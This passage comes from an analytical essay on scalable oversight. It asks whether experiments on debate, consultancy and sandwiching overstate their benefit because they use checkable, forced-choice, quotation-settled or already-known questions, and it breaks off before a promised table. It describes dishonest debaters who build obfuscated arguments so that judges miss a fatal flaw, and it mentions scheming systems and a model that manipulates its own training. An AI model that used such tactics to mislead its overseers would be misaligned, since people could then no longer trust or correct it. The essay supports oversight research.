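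Testing on new questions of the same kind can expose that sort of luck, but it cannot show that a protocol has improved only on checkable tasks. Suppose tuning raises protocol A's uplift on checkable judgments from 15 to 25 points and leaves it at 3 on the rest. The 10-point gain is real and will hold up on fresh checkable questions. But the true uplift rises only from 5.4 to 7.4 points, so the bias from choosing checkable tasks grows from 9.6 to 17.6 points.

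AI agents can now do this kind of tuning quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels, and measured progress by performance gap recovered. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude Achieves 97% Success Rate in Automated AI Alignment Research* reports that human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and that the agents reached 97% in five more days. On datasets the agents had not seen, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The agents' methods brought no statistically significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

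A later study of agents working on ten alignment failures, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), had better results. Its best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the model it produced also behaved more safely in a separate audit of long conversations. Gains from tuning can therefore carry over widely or hardly at all. In both studies, though, researchers could tell how far the gains carried over because the new tasks could also be scored.

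## Does having one right answer make oversight look easier?

An exam question has one right answer that the examiner knows. Many of the judgments that oversight is meant to help with have no single known right answer. A careful supervisor asked whether a new AI system is safe to release might reply "probably", "only with restrictions" or "nobody can tell yet". If a protocol works partly because the right answer is always among the options, testing it on exam questions will overstate how much it helps with such judgments.

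### What a forced choice gives the judge

In most oversight experiments, people choose between two or four answers that researchers wrote in advance, so they don't have to think of the possible answers themselves. A doctor with a tired patient must work out which illnesses could explain the tiredness, and may never think of the right one. A judge asked to choose between anaemia and an underactive thyroid only has to compare the two.

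The judge also knows that one of the two options is correct, so any fault in one counts in favour of the other. Catching one debater in a serious error can therefore settle the question, even if the judge never followed the other debater's case. Outside the experiment, both debaters may be wrong, or each may be right about some patients, so catching the same error rules out only one possibility.

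Researchers also leave out questions on which the evidence is unclear or experts disagree, because they couldn't score the answers. The judge therefore never sees a question to which "neither" or "it depends" would be the best reply, and a protocol that discourages people from giving such replies does not score any worse for it.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 judgments to make, and only 60 have a right answer. People using protocol A give a confident verdict on all 100 and are right on 51 of the 60. A test can include only those 60, so the measured accuracy is 85%, and nobody finds out that the other 40 verdicts have no basis. Protocol B encourages people to withhold a verdict when the arguments don't settle the matter. They withhold on 34 of the 40 judgments that have no right answer, but also on 9 of the 60 that do.

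| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 60 with an answer | 51 | 45 |
| Wrong verdicts on the 60 | 9 | 6 |
| Verdicts withheld on the 60 | 0 | 9 |
| Verdicts on the 40 without an answer | 40 | 6 |
| Verdicts withheld on the 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Accuracy in the test | 85% | 75% |
| Share of all verdicts given that are right | 51% | 79% |

A scores 10 points higher than B on the test, although the laboratory could trust B's verdicts far more. A laboratory that must decide every case might still prefer A, but it should know that about half of A's verdicts are wrong or baseless. The bias formula leaves out the 40 judgments without an answer. The harm in those cases is that people who might have said "I can't tell" now feel sure.

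### Contested claims with settled answers

A debate about a controversial topic can still have one right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

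The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose labels rest on experts' checks against journal articles. GPT-4o screened them against six criteria, and the team then picked 121 by hand. The criteria required facts that could be checked in reliable sources and excluded vague claims and claims whose truth changed over time. A claim that closing schools in 2020 was justified would not have passed. So each claim had an answer, even though the public disagreed about the topic. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people with strong prior views reach an answer that experts have already established. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that they treated truth as a yes-or-no matter and studied only verifiable claims.

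The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy. If people are this poorly calibrated on claims that have answers, there is little reason to expect them to notice when a claim has none.

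In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a different sort of answer key. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them. One statement in each pair was true and the other false, and the key was which one was true. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

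Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. The debate group started below that because about half of the participants held a false belief about the general topic, which made the false statement more attractive. More than half of the 16-point uplift therefore brought people up to chance. That is still useful, because debate undid some of the damage from the false belief. But an open question doesn't come with two options to guess between, so a judge who gives up a false belief may be left with no answer.

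The debaters in this experiment had to keep to reasoning that matched their assigned side. Carro and colleagues added the rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words. Such drift would spoil an experiment in which one statement is true and the other false. But when both sides are partly right, agreement between the debaters could be the most useful thing a judge sees, and this rule would prevent it.

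### Debates without a key

An earlier experiment by the same group had no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral dilemmas and on contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they looked at its consistency.

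The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ruled on each question many times, with different models debating. Its verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time when the debaters spoke simultaneously and 77.7% of the time in consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own prior views explain much of this agreement. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whichever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. A judge can therefore give firm and fairly repeatable verdicts on questions that have no answer key, and base them partly on something as irrelevant as speaking order.

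This is close to what protocol A does with its 40 baseless verdicts, but it doesn't prove that people would do the same, because the judge was an AI model. Some of the dilemmas were also deliberately unambiguous, so a consistent verdict on them may well have been reasonable.

The team began this experiment with 300 questions and kept 145. They discarded every question on which any of the four debating models changed its stance when the wording changed, because the experiment depended on knowing what each model believed. This probably removed the most ambiguous questions, even though the experiment did not need an answer key. Requirements other than having checkable answers can also remove unclear cases.

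### Choosing an answer and writing one

Questions with a single right answer usually come with a list of options, but some datasets have no options. TriviaQA contains trivia questions for which a model must write its own answer. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems for which a model writes out its working and a final number. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested the same method of checking answers on these two datasets and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

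In Gorbett and Jana's method, one model answers a question and a second model reads the answer. If the second model assigns low probability to the answer's words, the answer may be wrong. They measured how well this works by the chance that the second model rates the words of a wrong answer as less likely than those of a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their baseline was the first model's uncertainty about its own answer.

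| Dataset | Answer format | Second model's surprise | First model's own uncertainty | Does a more capable second model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose an option | 0.727 | 0.595 | No visible relation |
| TriviaQA, no source text | Write an answer | 0.750 | 0.779 | Yes, on TriviaQA |
| GSM8K | Write out working and a number | 0.623 | 0.584 | No significant trend |

On MMLU, the second model clearly beat the baseline whether it was 6 or 47 points more accurate than the first. A second model of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, model pairs with a large accuracy gap scored 0.78 on average, and pairs with a small gap scored 0.59. Gorbett and Jana explain that a similar model may lack the same facts. A laboratory that tested only on MMLU would have concluded that a checker need not know more than the model it checks, which does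 not hold on TriviaQA.

These results support only part of the suspicion. The second model's surprise was about as informative on TriviaQA as on MMLU, so errors were no harder to detect when models had to write an answer. But the advantage over a simple baseline, the counterpart of uplift, disappeared. The comparison bears on the effect of supplying options, though the datasets also differ in subject and all the models were small (8 billion parameters at most). Because every question had an answer key, it can't show what happens when no answer is right. Researchers could isolate the effect of options by asking the same questions with and without them.

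Debate does not seem to need a pair of options either, at least when each proposed answer is definitely right or wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker judge saw one proposed answer and labeled it, with or without a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

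### Evidence that has to be added up

A question about safety can have a true answer and still differ from an exam question. Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of alignment research as an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Supervisors would make that estimate by weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Correlation can make a large difference in the case of ten papers that share an assumption. Suppose a supervisor starts with even odds that a system is safe, and each paper reports a result four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 4^10 to one, or about a million to one. If the shared assumption means that all ten amount to one result, the odds are only four to one, and the chance of scheming is 20% instead of about one in a million.

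Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols do not handle this well. Debate, as first proposed, splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the judge checks a disputed subclaim. In the example, the subclaims might be that each of the ten papers is sound. A judge could correctly confirm all ten and still end up with the wrong odds because the supervisor combined them incorrectly. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are related, and dependencies can appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

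They add that some subclaims will need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing protocols assume that a person can judge each one correctly. Splitting the claim may still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but whether they are easier in alignment research is an open question.

### What a defender of debate would dispute

A defender of debate could accept that safety evidence is uncertain and correlated but deny that debate can only link deductive steps. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, also co-wrote a proposal that goes some way towards this reply. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. For two papers,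 the second debater states how likely it is that both are sound, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The debater can therefore account for papers that are likely to be either both sound or both unsound. The first debater earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low.

The work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, since ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a protocol that takes less work for the same kinds of problem. In its example, an AI researcher argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most sound published papers support it, and claims that two-thirds do. If no majority really supports the assumption, the researcher must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it counted as support. An opponent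 who picks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the false claim, and ten independent picks would expose it at least 94% of the time.

If the researcher claims the support of only 50 of 99 papers, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the argument loses if the objection holds. They think people should distrust such arguments anyway when each step rests on fuzzy human judgment. Some true claims will also lose under this rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same drawback in their protocol because they think wrongly rejecting a delicate argument is safer than wrongly accepting one.

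The sensitivity condition also gives the defender an answer about correlated errors, because it allows for the worst case. In the two-thirds case, the chance of getting the majority wrong is at most four times the chance of getting any one paper wrong. If people misjudge each paper at most 5% of the time, they get the majority wrong at most 20% of the time, however the errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the chance with 99 papers would be below one in a million.

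The defender still has to assume a correct rule for inferring the main claim from the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on such a rule at the start, and that people can easily verify that it fits the case. One such rule is "the assumption is justified if most sound papers support it". In the example with ten papers, "the system is safe if all ten papers are sound" is a false rule, and checking the papers will not reveal that. A debater could add the shared assumption as an eleventh subclaim for the judge to examine, but somebody would first have to notice it. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these dependencies to stay unknown.

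The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can recognise a sound rule for weighing the evidence. They hardly need one for school exams and trivia, but choosing the rule may be the hardest part of a safety assessment. Researchers can test some of this skill with an answer key, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest having models predict sets of correlated events. However, the theorems do not cover judgments without an answer, because they model the human judge as a function that returns yes or no to every question, an assumption the testbeds share.

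### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well

Some evidence counts against this suspicion. People supervise some fuzzy tasks well, including writing and spotting a bus in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models write well partly because human ratings of writing are a reliable training signal. A protocol tested on crisp questions could work just as well on fuzzy tasks like these. The danger is with questions that have no settled answer or that most judges get wrong in the same way.

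Bowman's participants found the model less helpful on interpretive questions than on factual ones. This fits the suspicion that having one right answer makes oversight look easier, but they were describing their impressions of a single model. A stronger test would measure uplift on questions grouped by how much experts agree on the answers. If uplift stayed the same as agreement fell, having one right answer would be a poor explanation for good results. If uplift fell steadily, there would be reason to expect even less on questions that divide experts evenly.

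Debate might even make people more cautious where caution is right, since two strong opposing cases can show a judge that a question is open. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more accurate. Judgments were 61.3% accurate overall, and the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were 75% accurate. If confidence also dropped on questions without an answer, a laboratory could ignore low-confidence judgments and avoid much of the harm in the example of the 100 judgments. Neither that experiment nor the one on COVID-19 claims included such questions, so neither can show whether confidence drops on them.

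## Does evidence that settles a question make oversight look easier?

Oversight researchers often make a question hard for a judge by hiding the text that answers it. A judge who has not read a story cannot say how it ends, but one sentence from the last page may be enough to tell them. A protocol that works by revealing such sentences will do well on these tests, but may do much worse on judgments that no single piece of evidence can settle.

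### How a quotation decides a debate

In the usual experiment, the debaters have read a story from QuALITY and the judge has not. The debaters may quote from the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if the words appear there.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what an alien ship in one story is mainly concerned about. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The debater defending the correct answer can quote the ship telling the passengers that its masters "will be displeased" if they arrive damaged. The other debater has no such line to quote, because the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who has not read the story can therefore choose fairly safely.

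The judge here lacks the answer only because they haven't been given the story, and a well-chosen quotation supplies the part that matters. But someone who has to judge whether a safety method will still work on a far more capable model may have read every relevant paper and still not know. A debater can't settle that question with a quotation, because no existing text contains the answer.

### Debates about stories, 2022 to 2024

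The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges only 90 seconds with the story. Fourteen paid writers argued for right and wrong answers and picked up to three quotations to support each. The judges were 194 crowdworkers. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answers were most reliably tempting, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had both the quotations and the arguments, so the quotations helped but the arguments did not.

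The two writers in that experiment never replied to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in a second experiment. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% after also reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant. The baseline in both experiments already included the quotations, so the researchers were measuring what arguments add when judges already have the evidence, and they found no improvement.

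Later teams hid the story from judges completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Judges reached 84% accuracy after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges scored 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate gave no advantage.

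Michael and colleagues dropped questions that careful readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because a quotation could settle them. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, about 402 characters against 362, yet judges did worse with consultants. The amount of evidence therefore can't explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key passage from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage, but this advantage depends on the passage existing.

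Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% respectively.

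| Judge accuracy (%) | No arguments or quotations | Quotations only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round, brief look at the story | 68.0 | 73.3 | – | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, brief look at the story | – | 74.8 | – | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | – | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | – | – | 80 | 78 |
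| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | – | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48 | – | 54 | 76 |

On this one dataset, the uplift from debate ranges from about −3 to 28 points. It is highest when the baseline judge has no information about the story and lowest when the baseline judge already has the quotations.

Khan and colleagues then tested how much the quotations mattered by rerunning the debates and showing model judges only the arguments, only the verified quotations, or both. Judges did worst with only the arguments, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent details. They did best with only the quotations, because adding arguments helped the debater who was wrong. The team kept the arguments in its main experiment because that seemed closer to how people use these models.

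The human judges seem to have worked in a similar way. Of the 16 who completed a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The team also read every debate and consultancy in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 67% of those debates, the debater with the correct answer quoted poorly, often missing a passage that would have proved the point or exposed the opponent. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. The team did not report how common such questions were among the debates that judges got right, so the 26% doesn't show how much harder they are to judge.

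### Why researchers kept coming back to stories

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten ordinary benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge and no hidden text. Debate beat the best simple way of prompting the model on only one, TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to make models repeat common falsehoods. They also had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, and again saw no improvement on tasks such as MMLU.

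They therefore recommended hidden-text tasks, and QuALITY in particular, to anyone studying debate. Their reasons were sensible. If judges can answer a question themselves, they can ignore the debate, and the experimenter learns little about how debate works. QuALITY also includes readers' ratings of whether each question is answerable, so researchers can exclude questions that nobody could resolve. Finally, a model will readily argue for a wrong answer about a long story, but it often concedes in mathematics.

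Researchers could also score MMLU, which has an answer key, but the field's main testbed became a task on which debate was known to work. This is a stronger form of selection than choosing tasks with answer keys. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the type of task within a single study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They took nine question sets, turned every question into a choice between two answers, and drew 128 questions from each set.

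In three of the sets, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The text was an article in QuALITY and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and an expert's explanation of the answer in one version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. There was no hidden text in MMLU, TruthfulQA, school arithmetic, logic puzzles or the ordinary form of GPQA. The ninth set combined text with images, and the judge saw both.

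Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. In the main baseline, direct answering, the judge chose an answer without help. On the hidden-text sets, the researchers also tested giving the judge the article.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate's results against direct answering depended on whether there was a hidden text.

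| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the set with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate did not differ significantly from direct answering. Kenton and colleagues regarded the GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 judges as the best guide to real oversight, because both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate clearly helped these two judges when it gave them access to a text, but helped only a little or not at all when it did not.

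Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article. Debate passed on some of the article's contents, but less efficiently than giving the judge the article.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates without hidden text in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a mistake in logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. The puzzles therefore contained decisive evidence that the judge failed to recognise. On QuALITY, a program checks that a quotation is real, and the judge only has to see what it implies. The team doubted that people supervising very capable AI would have such a convenient check.

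If extra rounds of debate make judges more accurate, this is sometimes taken as a sign that they benefit from argument and not only from evidence. Khan and colleagues saw no gain from extra rounds on QuALITY, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. We would expect this if a quotation in the opening statement settles most questions. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one on the other types of task either, so quotations can't be the only explanation.

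### Newer debates without a hidden text

These experiments used models that developers have long since surpassed, and two studies from 2026 suggest that debate can help without a hidden text.

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no article to quote from, so the 16-point gain by human judges in the experiment on little-known technologies came from the arguments alone. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, still knew more about the topics than the judges did, but no program checked its claims. The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

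In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested judges on competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and let them see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Their scoring measure counted right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairs and made almost no difference for the other two. The consultancy was also fairer than Kenton and colleagues' main version, because the model defended an answer it had chosen itself.

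The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong answers that they would otherwise have approved. The critic could give them concrete evidence, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic had no advantage over the judge, and the judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

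Debate can help without a hidden text. But a failing input serves the same purpose as a quotation, since it is short, anyone can check it, and it settles the question. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because a program can verify the answers, and they left open whether the result would hold for tasks where no program can. Carro and colleagues' human experiment is better evidence that debate can work without anything the judge can check, though its judges ended only a little above chance.

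### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate rests on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the original design for large questions, the opponent picks a subclaim to attack, and the debaters keep splitting it until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this can fail. They tested debate with people in every role and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for this "obfuscated arguments" problem.

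Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test called Miller–Rabin can show, with near certainty, that the product of two enormous primes is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor, which is true of nine of the ranges.

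The honest debater knows that one of ten claims, each about a different range, is false, but has to attack one without knowing which. A guess has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right range. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten more. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of having reached the false claim. The judge therefore usually checks a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins even though both debaters know that the argument is wrong.

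Reading-comprehension tests can't reveal this problem. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so anyone who has the story can find the evidence against the wrong answer. Their debaters still missed the best quotation in many of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, but better debaters would miss it less often. In the prime-number case, making both debaters somewhat better doesn't help the honest one, because neither can find the factors.

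Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and took this as an encouraging sign for stronger AI. But they measured this trend on questions about stories. It could reverse on questions that allow obfuscated arguments, where a more skilled liar might be better at hiding the flaw in an argument.

The Miller–Rabin test can check answers to the prime-number question, so researchers could test for obfuscation on tasks with known answers. The bias comes from picking checkable tasks that also have short refutations the honest debater can find. Most popular testbeds have both properties, but a task can be checkable without having such refutations.

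### Making the other side find the flaw

Requiring debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a person can check may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI to check may be far too long to write out in a form that a person can follow.

In prover-estimator debate, one debater (the prover) splits a claim into subclaims and the other (the estimator) assigns each a probability. This changes who has to find the error, because the prover must pick a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

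In the example of the number that isn't prime, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator treats each range as equally likely to be that one, so it gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90%. Suppose the prover bets that the estimate for one range is too low. Nine times in ten, the range has no factor, so the true probability is 100% and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise, the true probability is 0% and the prover loses 0.9. On average, a prover who can't tell which range contains the factor gains nothing from these bets.

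Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. An honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover using not much more computation than the prover uses. This protection holds even when the false arguments are deliberately obscure. But an honest prover with a true claim is certain to win only under two assumptions.

First, the honest prover must be able to break the claim into subclaims and answer each one correctly. An AI that reaches the right conclusion but can't break its reasoning down this way gets no credit. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning not too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. This sensitivity, measured by ρ, is 4 in the earlier example in which two-thirds of papers support a claim. It is 10 for a ten-step argument in which every step has to be right, which is the maximum for an argument of that length.

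The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks quickly as ρ grows. If the final round is worth up to 1, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument splits. For three splits, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. A developer training a model on such small differences would need a great many debates to tell them from noise. An earlier version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

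The theorem is about idealised debaters, and the experiments described above used simpler kinds of debate. Story questions would probably be a favourable test of prover-estimator debate. Several passages often support the right answer, and any debater who has read the story can answer questions about those passages, so both assumptions would usually hold. The test would also include few of the true but delicate claims that the design rejects.

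### How much the difference between tasks shows

The contrast in Kenton and colleagues' results fits the suspicion that decisive evidence makes debate look better, but the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. Judges without the article had little information, while on the other tasks they could use what they already knew, which left less room for improvement. Debaters always knew something the judge didn't when the text was hidden, but they had no advantage when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself on mathematics or science. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, which would hurt debate most on tasks where direct answering is a realistic option.

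Model debaters often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer in mathematics, which makes the judge's choice easier. This honesty should have made debate look better on the tasks without a hidden text, but debate still showed little benefit there.

The two versions of GPQA come close to a controlled comparison, since they use the same questions and only one has a hidden text. But that text is an expert explanation, which gives the debaters better reasoning as well as something to quote, so the versions differ in two ways.

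Khan and colleagues' test with and without quotations is stronger evidence, because the questions and debaters stayed the same and the judge did not know the story in either condition. Verified quotations accounted for much of debate's success on QuALITY, at least with model judges. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 28-point uplift as a result about questions that a passage can settle, and to expect less where debaters have no comparable evidence to show. The finding that debate beats consultancy is better supported, since it held in all of Kenton and colleagues' types of task, though a laboratory would also want to know whether either one beats having no protocol.

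## Do overseers already know some of the answers?

Exam questions have answer keys because teachers know the answers, and teachers have usually taught those answers to students. Some participants in oversight experiments were once those students. One who studied biology may know which part of a cell supplies its energy without reading any argument about it. Models can learn the answers too, because developers train them on web text, where textbooks, past papers and worked solutions are common.

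Supervisors and models both bring background knowledge to a new research judgment, such as whether a safety method will still work on next year's model, but nobody can recall the answer.

Participants' prior knowledge partly cancels out of an experiment. Unaided participants know the same things as assisted ones, so subtracting the unaided baseline removes those answers from the uplift. Prior knowledge still matters when researchers compare assisted people with the model alone. If the people do better, they may have caught some of the model's mistakes by questioning it, or they may already have known the answers to questions it got wrong.

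### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In the first sandwiching experiment, people with a model's help beat the model's best score on MMLU by about 10 points. Bowman and colleagues thought this was partly due to participants' questioning techniques, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) checked the experiment's transcripts to see whether longer questioning was associated with better answers.

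On MMLU, participants who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People who took more than one turn were less often right, and so were people who restarted the conversation at least once. In the version of the paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues added that accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

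Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered from memory when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. The transcripts don't prove this. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so longer conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if every extra message helped, just as people who often see a doctor are less healthy than average.

Each MMLU question has four options. Assume that a person either knows the answer or guesses, and let *k* be the share they know. Guesses are right a quarter of the time, and unaided participants scored 57.2%, so:

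*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*) = 0.572

This gives *k* = 0.43. If the same person accepted the model's answers on the other 57% of questions, they would gain about 37 points (0.57 × 65.6), since the model was right 65.6% of the time with the best prompting method. Their total would be about 80%, compared with the 75.4% that assisted people actually scored. If they instead accepted the model's answers to plain questions, which were right 57.2% of the time, their total would be 75.6%.

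The whole gain on MMLU could therefore come from people who never weighed an argument, but that doesn't mean they behaved this way. The same calculation predicts 77.3% accuracy on QuALITY, very close to the observed 76.8%, although Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have been useless there because nobody could remember a story they hadn't had time to read. They found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether people judged the model's answers or merely accepted them.

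### Why 80% is too high

The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and on the questions they don't. In reality, people and models both tend to know widely taught facts and to struggle with obscure ones. If *m* is the model's overall accuracy and *q* is its accuracy on the questions people know, then:

score with the strategy = *k* + *m* − *k* × *q*

Independence means *q* equals *m*. If the model were right on 77% of the questions people knew, and therefore on 57% of the rest, the strategy would score 75.4%, the observed score. If the model were right on all of the questions people knew, the strategy would score 65.6% and people would add nothing.

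The assumption that people either know or guess is also crude. Someone who can rule out two options will be right half the time without knowing the answer. Others feel sure of a wrong answer and so don't defer when they should, which lowers the score.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people's correct answers overlap with a model's. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, on questions about facts, long texts, science and deception. The people's majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test items and the model on 68.9%. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of items, but this happened on 8.9%.

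So even a perfect rule for deciding whom to believe would have gained at most 8.9 points over the model. The team tried rules based on how confident each side was, and combining the answers this way gained 0.4 points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

### The baseline to beat

The strategy beats the model only on questions that people know and the model gets wrong. As models improve, fewer such questions remain. The table applies the calculation that assumes independence to models of different accuracy, keeping the share of questions people know themselves at 43%.

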